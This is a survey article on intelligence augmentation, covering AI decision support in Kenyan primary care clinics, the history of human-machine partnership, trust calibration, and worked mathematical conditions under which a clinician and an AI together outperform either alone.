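# Intelligence augmentation: AI support for human decisions, how it is tested, and how it affects trust

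## What intelligence augmentation is, and what it means to trust it

Intelligence augmentation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to improve decisions that a person still makes and is responsible for. The AI may supply an estimate, a warning or a draft, and the person decides what to do with it. In automation, the machine makes the decision and carries it out. Researchers mainly study whether people decide better with the AI than without it, and whether they come to trust it as much as it deserves.

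Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool named AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions during consultations. The clinician is usually a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and often has no senior colleague to ask. She enters a diagnosis and an antibiotic in the electronic record. When she leaves the medication field, AI Consult sends the record to a language model, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell icon that she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a visit in which a red flag helped the clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic. She could also have closed the pop-up and kept the prescription. Engineers call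 this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the decision, or can change it, before it takes effect.

### Origins of the idea

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the idea its first well-known form. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compared amplifying intelligence to using a steam engine, which turns a small force on its controls into a very large one. Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way because he saw problem-solving as mostly selection. A person states the criteria for a good answer, and a machine generates and checks far more candidates than the person could examine. *Intelligence Amplifier*, a TIME news report on the proposal, quoted him as saying that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The difficulty is in picking them out, so he wanted to amplify people's ability to select.

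Four years later, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Computers of the time solved problems that people had already fully formulated. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to take part in decisions without a rigid program fixed in advance. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work. He expected the pair to outperform a person working alone. He did not ask whether it would outperform a computer working alone, a question that hardly arose in 1960 but does now.

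Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. His 1962 report defined augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". He counted faster understanding, better solutions and solutions to previously insoluble problems as gains. In 1968 he demonstrated a working system with nearly all the elements of later personal computing.

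Zhou, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Augmentation*, trace this lineage and distinguish augmentation, which aims to make people smarter, from AI, which aims to make machines smarter, though the two share much of their technology. They also describe augmentation as people and AI together outperforming either one alone. This standard, complementarity, is more demanding than an augmentation gain, which is the amount by which a person with AI outperforms the same person without it. Complementarity is possible only if the person and the AI are each right on some cases where the other is wrong, so a tool can deliver a large augmentation gain without it.

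### Between full control and full automation

Early engineers divided work between people and machines by asking which did each task better. The psychologist Paul Fitts published the best-known list of their relative strengths in 1951. He credited people with perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgment and storing large amounts of information for a long time, and machines with speed, force, repetition and computation. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that newer systems now rival or exceed people at some tasks that such lists assign to people. They suggest that designers may have to divide tasks along a continuum that shifts with the context.

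In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a rough continuum of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. A human is therefore in the loop, in the sense above, only up to level 6. Later work split the task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that a system might automate the analysis fully and the choice hardly at all, as AI Consult roughly does.

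### Four ways to divide the work

The levels describe how much the machine does. The timing of the AI's input matters just as much to the person making the decision, and four arrangements recur.

With **advice before the decision**, a person asks for the AI's view, or receives it unasked, and then makes up her mind. In the first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button during the visit and chose a topic for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct and usable feedback. Another drawback of early advice is that a person who reads the AI's answer first may never form her own.

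In **a check after the decision**, the person decides first and the AI then looks for mistakes. The second version of AI Consult runs in the background on every visit and interrupts only for serious concerns. Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. The check instead runs as the clinician leaves each field, after she has made a decision but before anyone has acted on it.

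Software can be used to set how much human attention each case gets. In a screening programme, for example, it can score every image and send those with low scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. People still read every image. The dangerous errors are the cases that the software wrongly ranks as safe, because people examine them least.

**Emergency action with an override.** When there is no time for advice, a system can act first and let the person override it. A collision-avoidance system in a fighter aircraft can leave the flying to the pilot until a crash is imminent, then pull the aircraft up unless the pilot overrides it. This arrangement is the closest to automation, since the machine acts before anyone approves. It also depends on the person knowing that the override exists. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) cites the Boeing 737 MAX,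 whose automatic flight-control system, MCAS, depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The manual did not describe the system, and Boeing did not train pilots to switch to manual control, so crews had little chance of using the override.

### Trust, reliance and what they should match

People use the word "trust" for several things that researchers measure separately. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that remains a standard reference, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. More simply, trust is a willingness to depend on the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and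 the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Some Penda clinicians wrote up their notes late, so the patient might already have gone for the medicine when the alert arrived.

Reliability is how often and how consistently the AI's advice is right under the conditions of use. Utility is how much better the decisions, or their results, are with the AI than without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports reliability, reliance and utility from one randomised trial of AI Consult, published in 2026. On reliability, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. On reliance, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of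 those cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The findings on utility depended on the measure. The panel judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it, a difference well within chance. As for trust, a clinician named Njeri, in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, welcomed the alerts as feedback. None of these measures can replace another, and even the reliability figure is incomplete because it covers the alerts the tool raised but not the errors it missed.

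Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is for the task at hand. Lee and See describe two failures of calibration, overtrust and distrust, and give an industrial example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The corresponding behaviours are over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

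Psychologists have named two tendencies behind such behaviour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less often than a person. One wrong decision is not enough to establish either. A clinician who follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes make an error as a result, and may have had no good reason to doubt the tool that time.

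Lee and See therefore argue that trust should be more than correct on average. It should also have resolution, meaning that a large change in the system's capability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, meaning that a person trusts the functions that work well and doubts the ones that do not. In a hypothetical example, a clinician sees 100 patients, 90 with common conditions, on which the AI is very good, and 10 with unusual ones, on which it is poor.

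| Who decides | Right on 90 common cases | Right on 10 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 81 | 8 | 89 |
| AI alone | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| Clinician follows the AI on common cases only | 86 | 8 | 94 |
| Clinician follows the AI on every case | 86 | 2 | 88 |

At first she is wary and follows the AI only on common conditions, and together they make 94 correct decisions, more than either would alone. Over the next months she sees it succeed many times, mostly on common conditions, because most of her cases are common ones. Her score on a trust questionnaire rises, and she starts to follow the AI on every case. The total then falls to 88, one fewer than she achieved without the AI, even though the AI has not changed. She might correctly say that it is right 88% of the time, so her trust is accurate on average but wrong for the ten patients who needed her own judgment.

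### The case for the approach

The most direct argument for augmentation is that a second judge catches errors. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access to it, which shows what alerts they would have seen. Staff filed five patient-safety reports from that group, and in three of them the hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died; the tool had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. These are a handful of cases judged in hindsight, but they illustrate how a second judge could catch errors. Access to the tool did not always prevent such lapses, however, and Korom and colleagues found three similar cases among clinicians who had it. In one, an infant died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not display reliably, and it is unclear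 whether the clinician saw them.

Accountability is a different kind of reason to leave decisions to people. Patients, employers and courts can ask a clinician why she prescribed a drug, and some laws now require human oversight so that someone can answer for a decision. Shneiderman adds that making people responsible for mistakes pushes designers to provide audit trails and clearer feedback about what the machine is doing. The strength of this argument depends on how much control the person has. Someone who signs off hundreds of outputs without time to examine them takes the blame for decisions she didn't make.

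Augmentation also lets people expand their use of AI gradually. Penda began with fixed decision trees in 2019, moved to the on-request tool in 2024, audited 100 of that tool's cases for harm, and only then built the version that checks every visit. Cars have similarly progressed from anti-lock brakes and cruise control to lane-keeping and automatic braking. At each step, people can still stop a bad decision, and they can use the records to judge whether the next step is safe.

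Many objections to augmentation rest on the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects it. He replaces the single line of the ten levels, which runs from human control to automation, with two separate axes, and argues that a good design can provide high levels of both. His example is a pump for pain relief after surgery. A plain drip offers little automation and little control. A machine that sets every dose from body sensors adds automation but leaves the patient no say, although sensors do not measure the pain she feels. A hand trigger with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes gives her control with little automation. The design he prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, blocks overdoses, explains the limits to the patient and reports to a hospital control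 centre. He does not want every device to combine high automation with high control, because airbags and pacemakers have to act without waiting for anyone, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warns that both excessive automation and excessive human control can be deadly.

The framework is persuasive as a guide to design, but it is not evidence about performance, and Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. In his best examples, such as a lift or a digital camera, the person chooses the goal and the machine works out how to achieve it. Medical diagnosis is different because the clinician and the AI both judge what is wrong with the patient, and when they disagree, one judgment has to be set aside.

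### Whether the person still adds anything

The main doubt about augmentation is that a person working with an AI may do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 cases right and a clinician working alone gets 85. When she works with the AI, she overrides it ten times, correcting three errors and replacing seven right answers with wrong ones, so together they get 91 right. That is six more than she gets alone, so a trial comparing only those two conditions would look like a success, but it is four fewer than the AI gets alone. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could override by mistake.

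The premise is now plausible. Korom and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models often outperformed physicians on benchmarks, and models have improved a great deal since. But people may still miss the errors that remain. In a simulation reported by Medical Economics, 20 primary care doctors handled patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and 19 of them sent at least one draft that contained an error. Long use may make this worse. Shneiderman, though optimistic, lists the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the unsolved problems, and the arrangement depends on the person's skill when the AI fails.

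Defenders of augmentation can reply that a benchmark gives the AI and the doctor the same information, whereas a clinic does not. The clinician can see the patient and knows which drugs are in stock. Penda's staff asked for the tool to take account of locally available medicines, and one complained that it flagged injections in red even after the notes recorded that the patient could keep nothing down. In cases like these, a clinician may be right to override even an AI that is more accurate overall. In the Kenyan trial, however, the panel judged the clinicians' responses to the 1,000 red alerts justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Clinicians had followed the advice in full only 195 times, so the panel must have judged most of their departures from it unjustified.

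## Theory: when a person and an AI together can be more accurate than either

Much of the theory of complementarity is about how often only the person is right, and how well she can tell those cases from the ones where only the AI is right.

Let P(person), P(AI) and P(pair) be the probabilities of a correct decision by the person alone, the AI alone and the person using the AI. An augmentation gain means P(pair) > P(person), and complementarity means that P(pair) > P(AI) also holds.

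### Eight patterns and one inequality

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify yes-or-no decisions by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. They call the eight possible combinations "reliance patterns". Some of their labels use "over-reliance" for good outcomes, so the table gives plainer names. The last column shows the number of cases of each pattern in the example that follows.

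| Person at first | AI | Final decision | Plain name | Cases in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error escaped | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right advice rejected | 21(1 − q) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice accepted | 21q |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong advice accepted | 11(1 − r) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice rejected | 11r |
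| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer dropped | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer kept | 64 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. Both are right about 64 patients, only the doctor about 11, only the AI about 21, and neither about the remaining 4. The doctor alone is right about 75 patients and the AI alone about 85. Let r be the share of the 11 in which she overrules the AI, and q the share of the 21 in which she accepts its advice. If she keeps every answer they agree on, together they get 64 + 11r + 21q right.

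The AI's own score is 64 + 21, so the pair beats it only if 11r + 21q > 21, which rearranges to

11r > 21(1 − q).

The left side is the number of AI errors that the doctor corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers that she rejects. By the same steps, the pair beats the doctor alone only if 21q > 11(1 − r). Campagner and colleagues call these two conditions human correction and algorithmic correction. They prove that, as long as the pair keeps every answer on which the doctor and the AI agree, both conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

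| r | q | Pair gets right | Better than the doctor (75)? | Better than the AI (85)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 96 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 88.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 83.4 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 82 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 79.9 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 71.5 | No | No |

In the third row, the doctor catches every one of the AI's errors, but the pair is still less accurate than the AI alone because she rejects too much good advice. Even with r at 1, she must accept more than 10 of the 21 correct suggestions for the pair to outperform the AI.

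The fourth row describes a doctor who accepts 70% of the advice she disagrees with, whether it is right or wrong. If she accepts a share s of it this way, the pair gets 75 + 10s right, which rises from her own score to the AI's but never exceeds it. Complementarity depends on her accepting right advice more often than wrong advice. How often people follow an AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, but their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

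The fifth row uses values measured in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and they had first been wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. At those rates, the doctor in the example would make five more correct decisions than she makes alone and five fewer than the AI.

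Better displays may not help people judge when to follow an AI's advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They followed correct advice in 50.8% of trials with the plainest of four interfaces and 58.0% with the richest, but they also followed wrong advice more often, in 16.1% of trials compared with 14.1%. With the richest interface, they were more willing to follow the AI but not detectably better at judging its advice.

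### Broken legs, real and imagined

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known description of the cases that only the person gets right. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction made "broken leg" the standard name for a relevant fact that a person knows but the formula does not include. The Penda clinician who wanted to give an injection because the patient could keep nothing down was relying on a similar fact.

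The person can add something only if broken legs exist, but their existence isn't enough. In the example, 11 patients are real exceptions, but the doctor also mistakenly sees a reason to depart from the AI in 21 others. Her corrections improve accuracy only if she finds real exceptions more often than she sees false ones. This is harder when real exceptions are rare, because even a low rate of false alarms can then produce more false exceptions than real ones.

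### Why independent errors matter

The numbers in the example are close to what independent errors would produce. If a doctor who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time made mistakes independently, both would be right in about 64% of cases (75% × 85%).

Suppose the doctor and the AI keep the same scores but their errors overlap more, so that both are right about 73 patients, only the doctor about 2, only the AI about 12 and neither about 13. The best possible pair now scores 87 instead of 96. Even if the doctor catches both of the AI's correctable errors, she must accept more than 83% of its correct advice when she is wrong to beat its score, compared with 48% before. If the two never erred on the same patient, a perfect choice between them would get all 100 right. Testing the doctor and the AI separately would give the same two scores in all three cases.

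Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much combining two independent judgments can help. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive judgment, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%, because so many people are healthy that false positives far outnumber true ones. After two independent positives, it is 83.1%. If treatment requires at least a 50% chance of illness, it would be justified only when both judgments are positive.

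The same calculation goes wrong if the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray. Their agreement then comes partly from the same evidence, and a doctor who counts that evidence twice becomes too confident. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. They prove that, for common measures of loss, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information it brings minus a penalty for using the help badly. When the penalty is larger than that value, AI help makes the person's decisions worse, even if the advice is informative.

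A decision-maker may also be unsure how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows the quality of her own estimate and how it relates to the AI's, but has only a lower bound on how closely the AI's estimate tracks the truth. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can be sure of improving on her own estimate by adding a cautious correction based on the AI's. If their errors are positively correlated, she has this guarantee only when the AI is good enough, and her own estimate noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. Byun and Wilder also compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, the only one that produced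 a negative correlation was telling the model to reason as a contrarian about the experiments.

### Limits that no rule can escape

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that if a fixed formula replaces the doctor's judgment of each disagreement, almost any such formula can be less accurate in some settings than either the doctor or the AI alone. Average accuracies don't show who is right in a given case, but the theorem covers rules that use much more information. Each judge states a probability for every case, and the probabilities are calibrated, so that among patients given a 70% chance of illness, 70% are ill. A rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule never does worse than the *less* accurate judge, in any possible setting, it must always follow the same judge, except when the other is completely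 certain.

An example with 200 patients, built using the method of the proof, shows how a sensible rule can fail. The rule averages the two probabilities and diagnoses illness when the average is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Healthy | 33% | 78% | 56% |
| 20 | Healthy | 78% | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | Ill | 33% | 100% | 67% |
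| 10 | Ill | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 70 | Ill | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| 70 | Ill | 78% | 100% | 89% |

Both judges are calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 30 patients a 33% probability of being ill, and 10 of them are. Using the same 50% cut-off, she is wrong about the 30 patients in the second and third groups, and the AI is wrong about 30 others. Averaging their probabilities gives the wrong answer for the 40 patients in the first two groups, so it does worse than either judge alone. Following the more confident judge gives the same 40 errors. Classifying patients as healthy whenever the probabilities were 33% and 78% would work very well here, but it would fail in a setting where most such patients were ill.

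The rule has no information about how the two judges' errors are related. Peng and colleagues say this can be overcome if the judgments are independent, or if there are past cases that record both judgments and the true outcome. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, had already proved conditions under which complementarity is impossible and constructed examples in which it is achievable. A doctor who examines the patient also has more information than the two probabilities, so the theorem does not rule out her doing better than both.

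Berger and colleagues tried to preserve independence by having one person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break any tie. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, twice as often as people who were shown its advice switched to its answer. But they rejected its answer in only 47% of the disagreements in which it was wrong, presumably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. At these rates the pair in the worked example would score 84, one point below the AI alone, and a second person would have to judge a third of the cases.

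Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a stricter limit. They assume a yes-or-no question on which each judge receives a signal with normally distributed noise, and this signal determines both the judge's answer and confidence. They consider every rule for combining judgments that uses only the two answers and two confidence levels, so their analysis excludes discussion that leads to a new answer. They conclude that the pair can be more accurate than either judge alone only if the correlation between the judges' errors is below a threshold. For equally accurate judges who do little better than guessing, the threshold is roughly their accuracy, or about 0.5.

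They also show that below the threshold, the largest achievable gain in the worst case lies between D / (2√π × √(1 + D²)) and √(2/π) × √(D × e). Here D is the difference between the judges in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and e is the better judge's error rate. In 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, the gain averaged 4.2% for pairs below the threshold and 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero, for pairs at or above it.

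The data are more convincing than the formulas. The threshold formula is exact only near chance. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold correlation of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper uses a threshold of 0.8 for such a pair. Both bounds also fall to zero when the judges' confidence is equally informative, yet in the same signal model two such judges can gain accuracy by averaging their signals. If the noise in the signals has correlation c, averaging multiplies their sensitivity by √(2/(1 + c)), which is above 1 unless the correlation is perfect. With c at 0.8, two judges who are each right 80% of the time would together reach about 81%. For equally good judges, then, shared errors can shrink the gain until it is hardly worth having, but it seems to disappear only when the correlation is perfect.

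### The "dominance trap" in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their patterns to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI, and the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real ones. The last two columns of the table come from dividing the published counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Wrong advice rejected (r) | Right advice accepted (q) |
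|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

All seven show an augmentation gain, but only the last three show complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who failed to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less ready to correct it.

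Under-reliance on the AI explains the counts better than excessive deference does, and it was the main fault. In the four failures, clinicians stood by their own right answers in 85% to 91% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but they accepted only 16% to 41% of its correct advice. On the knee scans, they fell short of the AI because they rejected its correct advice 238 times and its wrong advice only 202 times.

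A stronger AI also makes the inequality harder to satisfy, regardless of how people react to it. In all three studies that reached complementarity, the AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians in the colitis study accepted only a third of the AI's correct advice, but this was enough because they only had to beat their own unaided score. Seven studies are not enough to separate a psychological effect of a dominant AI from this arithmetic effect.

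The assumption that people keep the answers they share with the AI did not hold in the spinal study. Clinicians abandoned 10 shared wrong answers and 16 shared right ones, but they handled disagreements with the AI well enough to gain nine percentage points in accuracy overall. For such cases, Campagner and colleagues prove a more general condition: the net benefit from settling disagreements must exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

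### Passing whole cases to a person

In joint judgment, the person sees the AI's advice on every case and decides when to believe it. In a deferral system, software decides when to rely on the AI. It uses past cases to learn where the AI tends to fail, sends new cases of that kind to a person and leaves the rest to the AI. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a version that sends each case either to the AI or to one of several human experts.

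The same arithmetic applies to deferral. Suppose the software passes 20 of the 100 patients to the doctor, including 9 of the 11 whom only she would get right and 3 of the 21 whom only the AI would. The total correct is 85 + 9 − 3 = 91. Deferral beats the AI if the software passes on more cases of the first kind than of the second, so the software has to tell the two kinds apart, as the doctor did. It learns from thousands of recorded outcomes, while a doctor may never hear how most of her overrides turned out. With deferral, the doctor also judges without the AI's influence and has 20 patients to consider instead of 100.

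On the other hand, nobody reviews the remaining 80 decisions, so those cases are automated. Deferral also loses the benefit of combining evidence, as in the rare-disease example, because one judge decides each case alone. And if the AI is confidently wrong about a patient with a broken leg, the software may not pass the case on.

### What the inequality leaves out

Advice can make a person less accurate because considering it takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid whose advice is right 70% of the time. She accepts the advice half the time. When she rejects it, she has less time left to solve the problem herself and is right only 40% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, below the 60% she would reach without looking at the advice. She would have to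 accept more than two-thirds of the advice to exceed 60%.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes cost in the definition of complementarity. It subtracts λc from the pair's gain over the better of the two judges, where c is the cost of the interaction and λ is the improvement an institution demands per unit of cost. In the second row of the table of r and q, the pair makes 3.4 more correct decisions per 100 than the AI alone. If the doctor spends two minutes on each patient, each extra correct decision takes about an hour of her time. That may be worthwhile in cancer diagnosis but not in sorting routine mail.

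Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A doctor who catches four cancers the AI missed but orders six unnecessary scans lowers the pair's score by two, yet most patients would still want her involved. Accuracy can also rise overall while falling for one group of patients. The inequality also leaves out accountability, and a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower score in exchange for it.

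The inequality also applies only at one point in time, and AI systems change quickly. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy from 85% to 95% while the doctor stays at 75%. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 patients both are now right about 71, only the doctor about 4, only the AI about 24 and neither about 1. A doctor with r at 0.5 and q at 0.9 used to get 3.4 more cases right with the old AI's help than that AI did alone. She now gets 94.6 right, which is more than before but slightly fewer than the new AI's 95, so accuracy is no longer a reason to involve her.

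Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. In their model, if the AI improves but people's use of it doesn't, the AI alone eventually becomes the most accurate option. What happens before then depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the person and AI together are the most accurate at first, and the AI alone is later. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people less accurate before a better one helps them. With high overlap, the most accurate option switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone, with no stage where the two together are best. The model treats the overlap as roughly fixed, but Amin and colleagues note that it would change with new sensors or if people turned their attention to information the AI lacks.

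### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues argue that these gaps make complementarity a poor goal on its own. It is a relative measure that can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so it cannot help a doctor decide what to do with the patient in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues suggest using it as evidence of whether a patient, a judge or a regulator has good reason to accept the pair's decisions. A record of outperforming both the person and the AI working alone is a reason to think the procedure catches errors. The strength of that reason depends on how large the gain is, whether it lasts through updates and what resources it requires.

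On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always followed an error-free AI would be perfectly reliable, but the pair could not be more accurate than the AI alone. Conversely, an unskilled person and a bad AI might each be right 40% of the time and reach 50% together, which is complementarity but no better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic laboratory where an expert and a voice-recognition tool usually agree. Further interaction between them would add little accuracy and delay court cases, and the laboratory's reliability comes mainly from peer review, proficiency tests and validated limits on the tool's use.

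They therefore advise regulators not to require complementarity, and to ask instead for monitoring, incident reports and new validation after updates. The advice is sound, but institutions could use it to excuse a pair that is consistently less accurate than the AI alone. An institution that keeps a person in such a pair should be able to say what that person contributes besides accuracy, and to check that the contribution is real.

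## Laboratory experiments: how accurate people are with AI advice

Most laboratory experiments ask people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice, so that researchers can measure how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Its 110 participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw an AI's answer and confidence rating, and could then revise their own. Each person did this 100 times. On average, they picked the right colour 55% of the time before the advice and 73% after it.

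Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people separate good AI advice from bad. Twenty of the papers used the two-answer design. Four, including some of those twenty, had experiments that showed the advice together with the case. Many real tools work more like this, but when the person's answer matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether she changed her mind or already agreed.

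### Measuring reliance from changed answers

Suppose two people each judge 100 yes-or-no cases with the same AI. Each initially agrees with the AI on 60 cases and keeps those answers. In the other 40, the AI is right 25 times and the person 15 times. Person A switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 25 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 15 where it is wrong. Person B switches in 20 of the 25 cases where it is right and in 1 of the 15 where it is wrong.

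| Measure | Calculation | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 81% | 81% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 53% | 53% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers ÷ initial disagreements | 60% | 85% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 60% | 80% |
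| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 60% | 93% |

These people score the same on the first two measures, although B handles disagreements far better. Eight of the 22 papers reported agreement fractions, and eight reported switch fractions. The last two measures are the rates q and r, which determine whether a pair can outperform its AI, and about ten papers reported them. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is the distance from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

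Researchers also define over-reliance differently. Some count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Others count only cases in which the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. The first method gives a higher count for the same behaviour, so over-reliance rates from different papers are often not comparable. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust questionnaires as a substitute, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

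### The average over 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of the older experiments. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many of them tested several designs or measured several outcomes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

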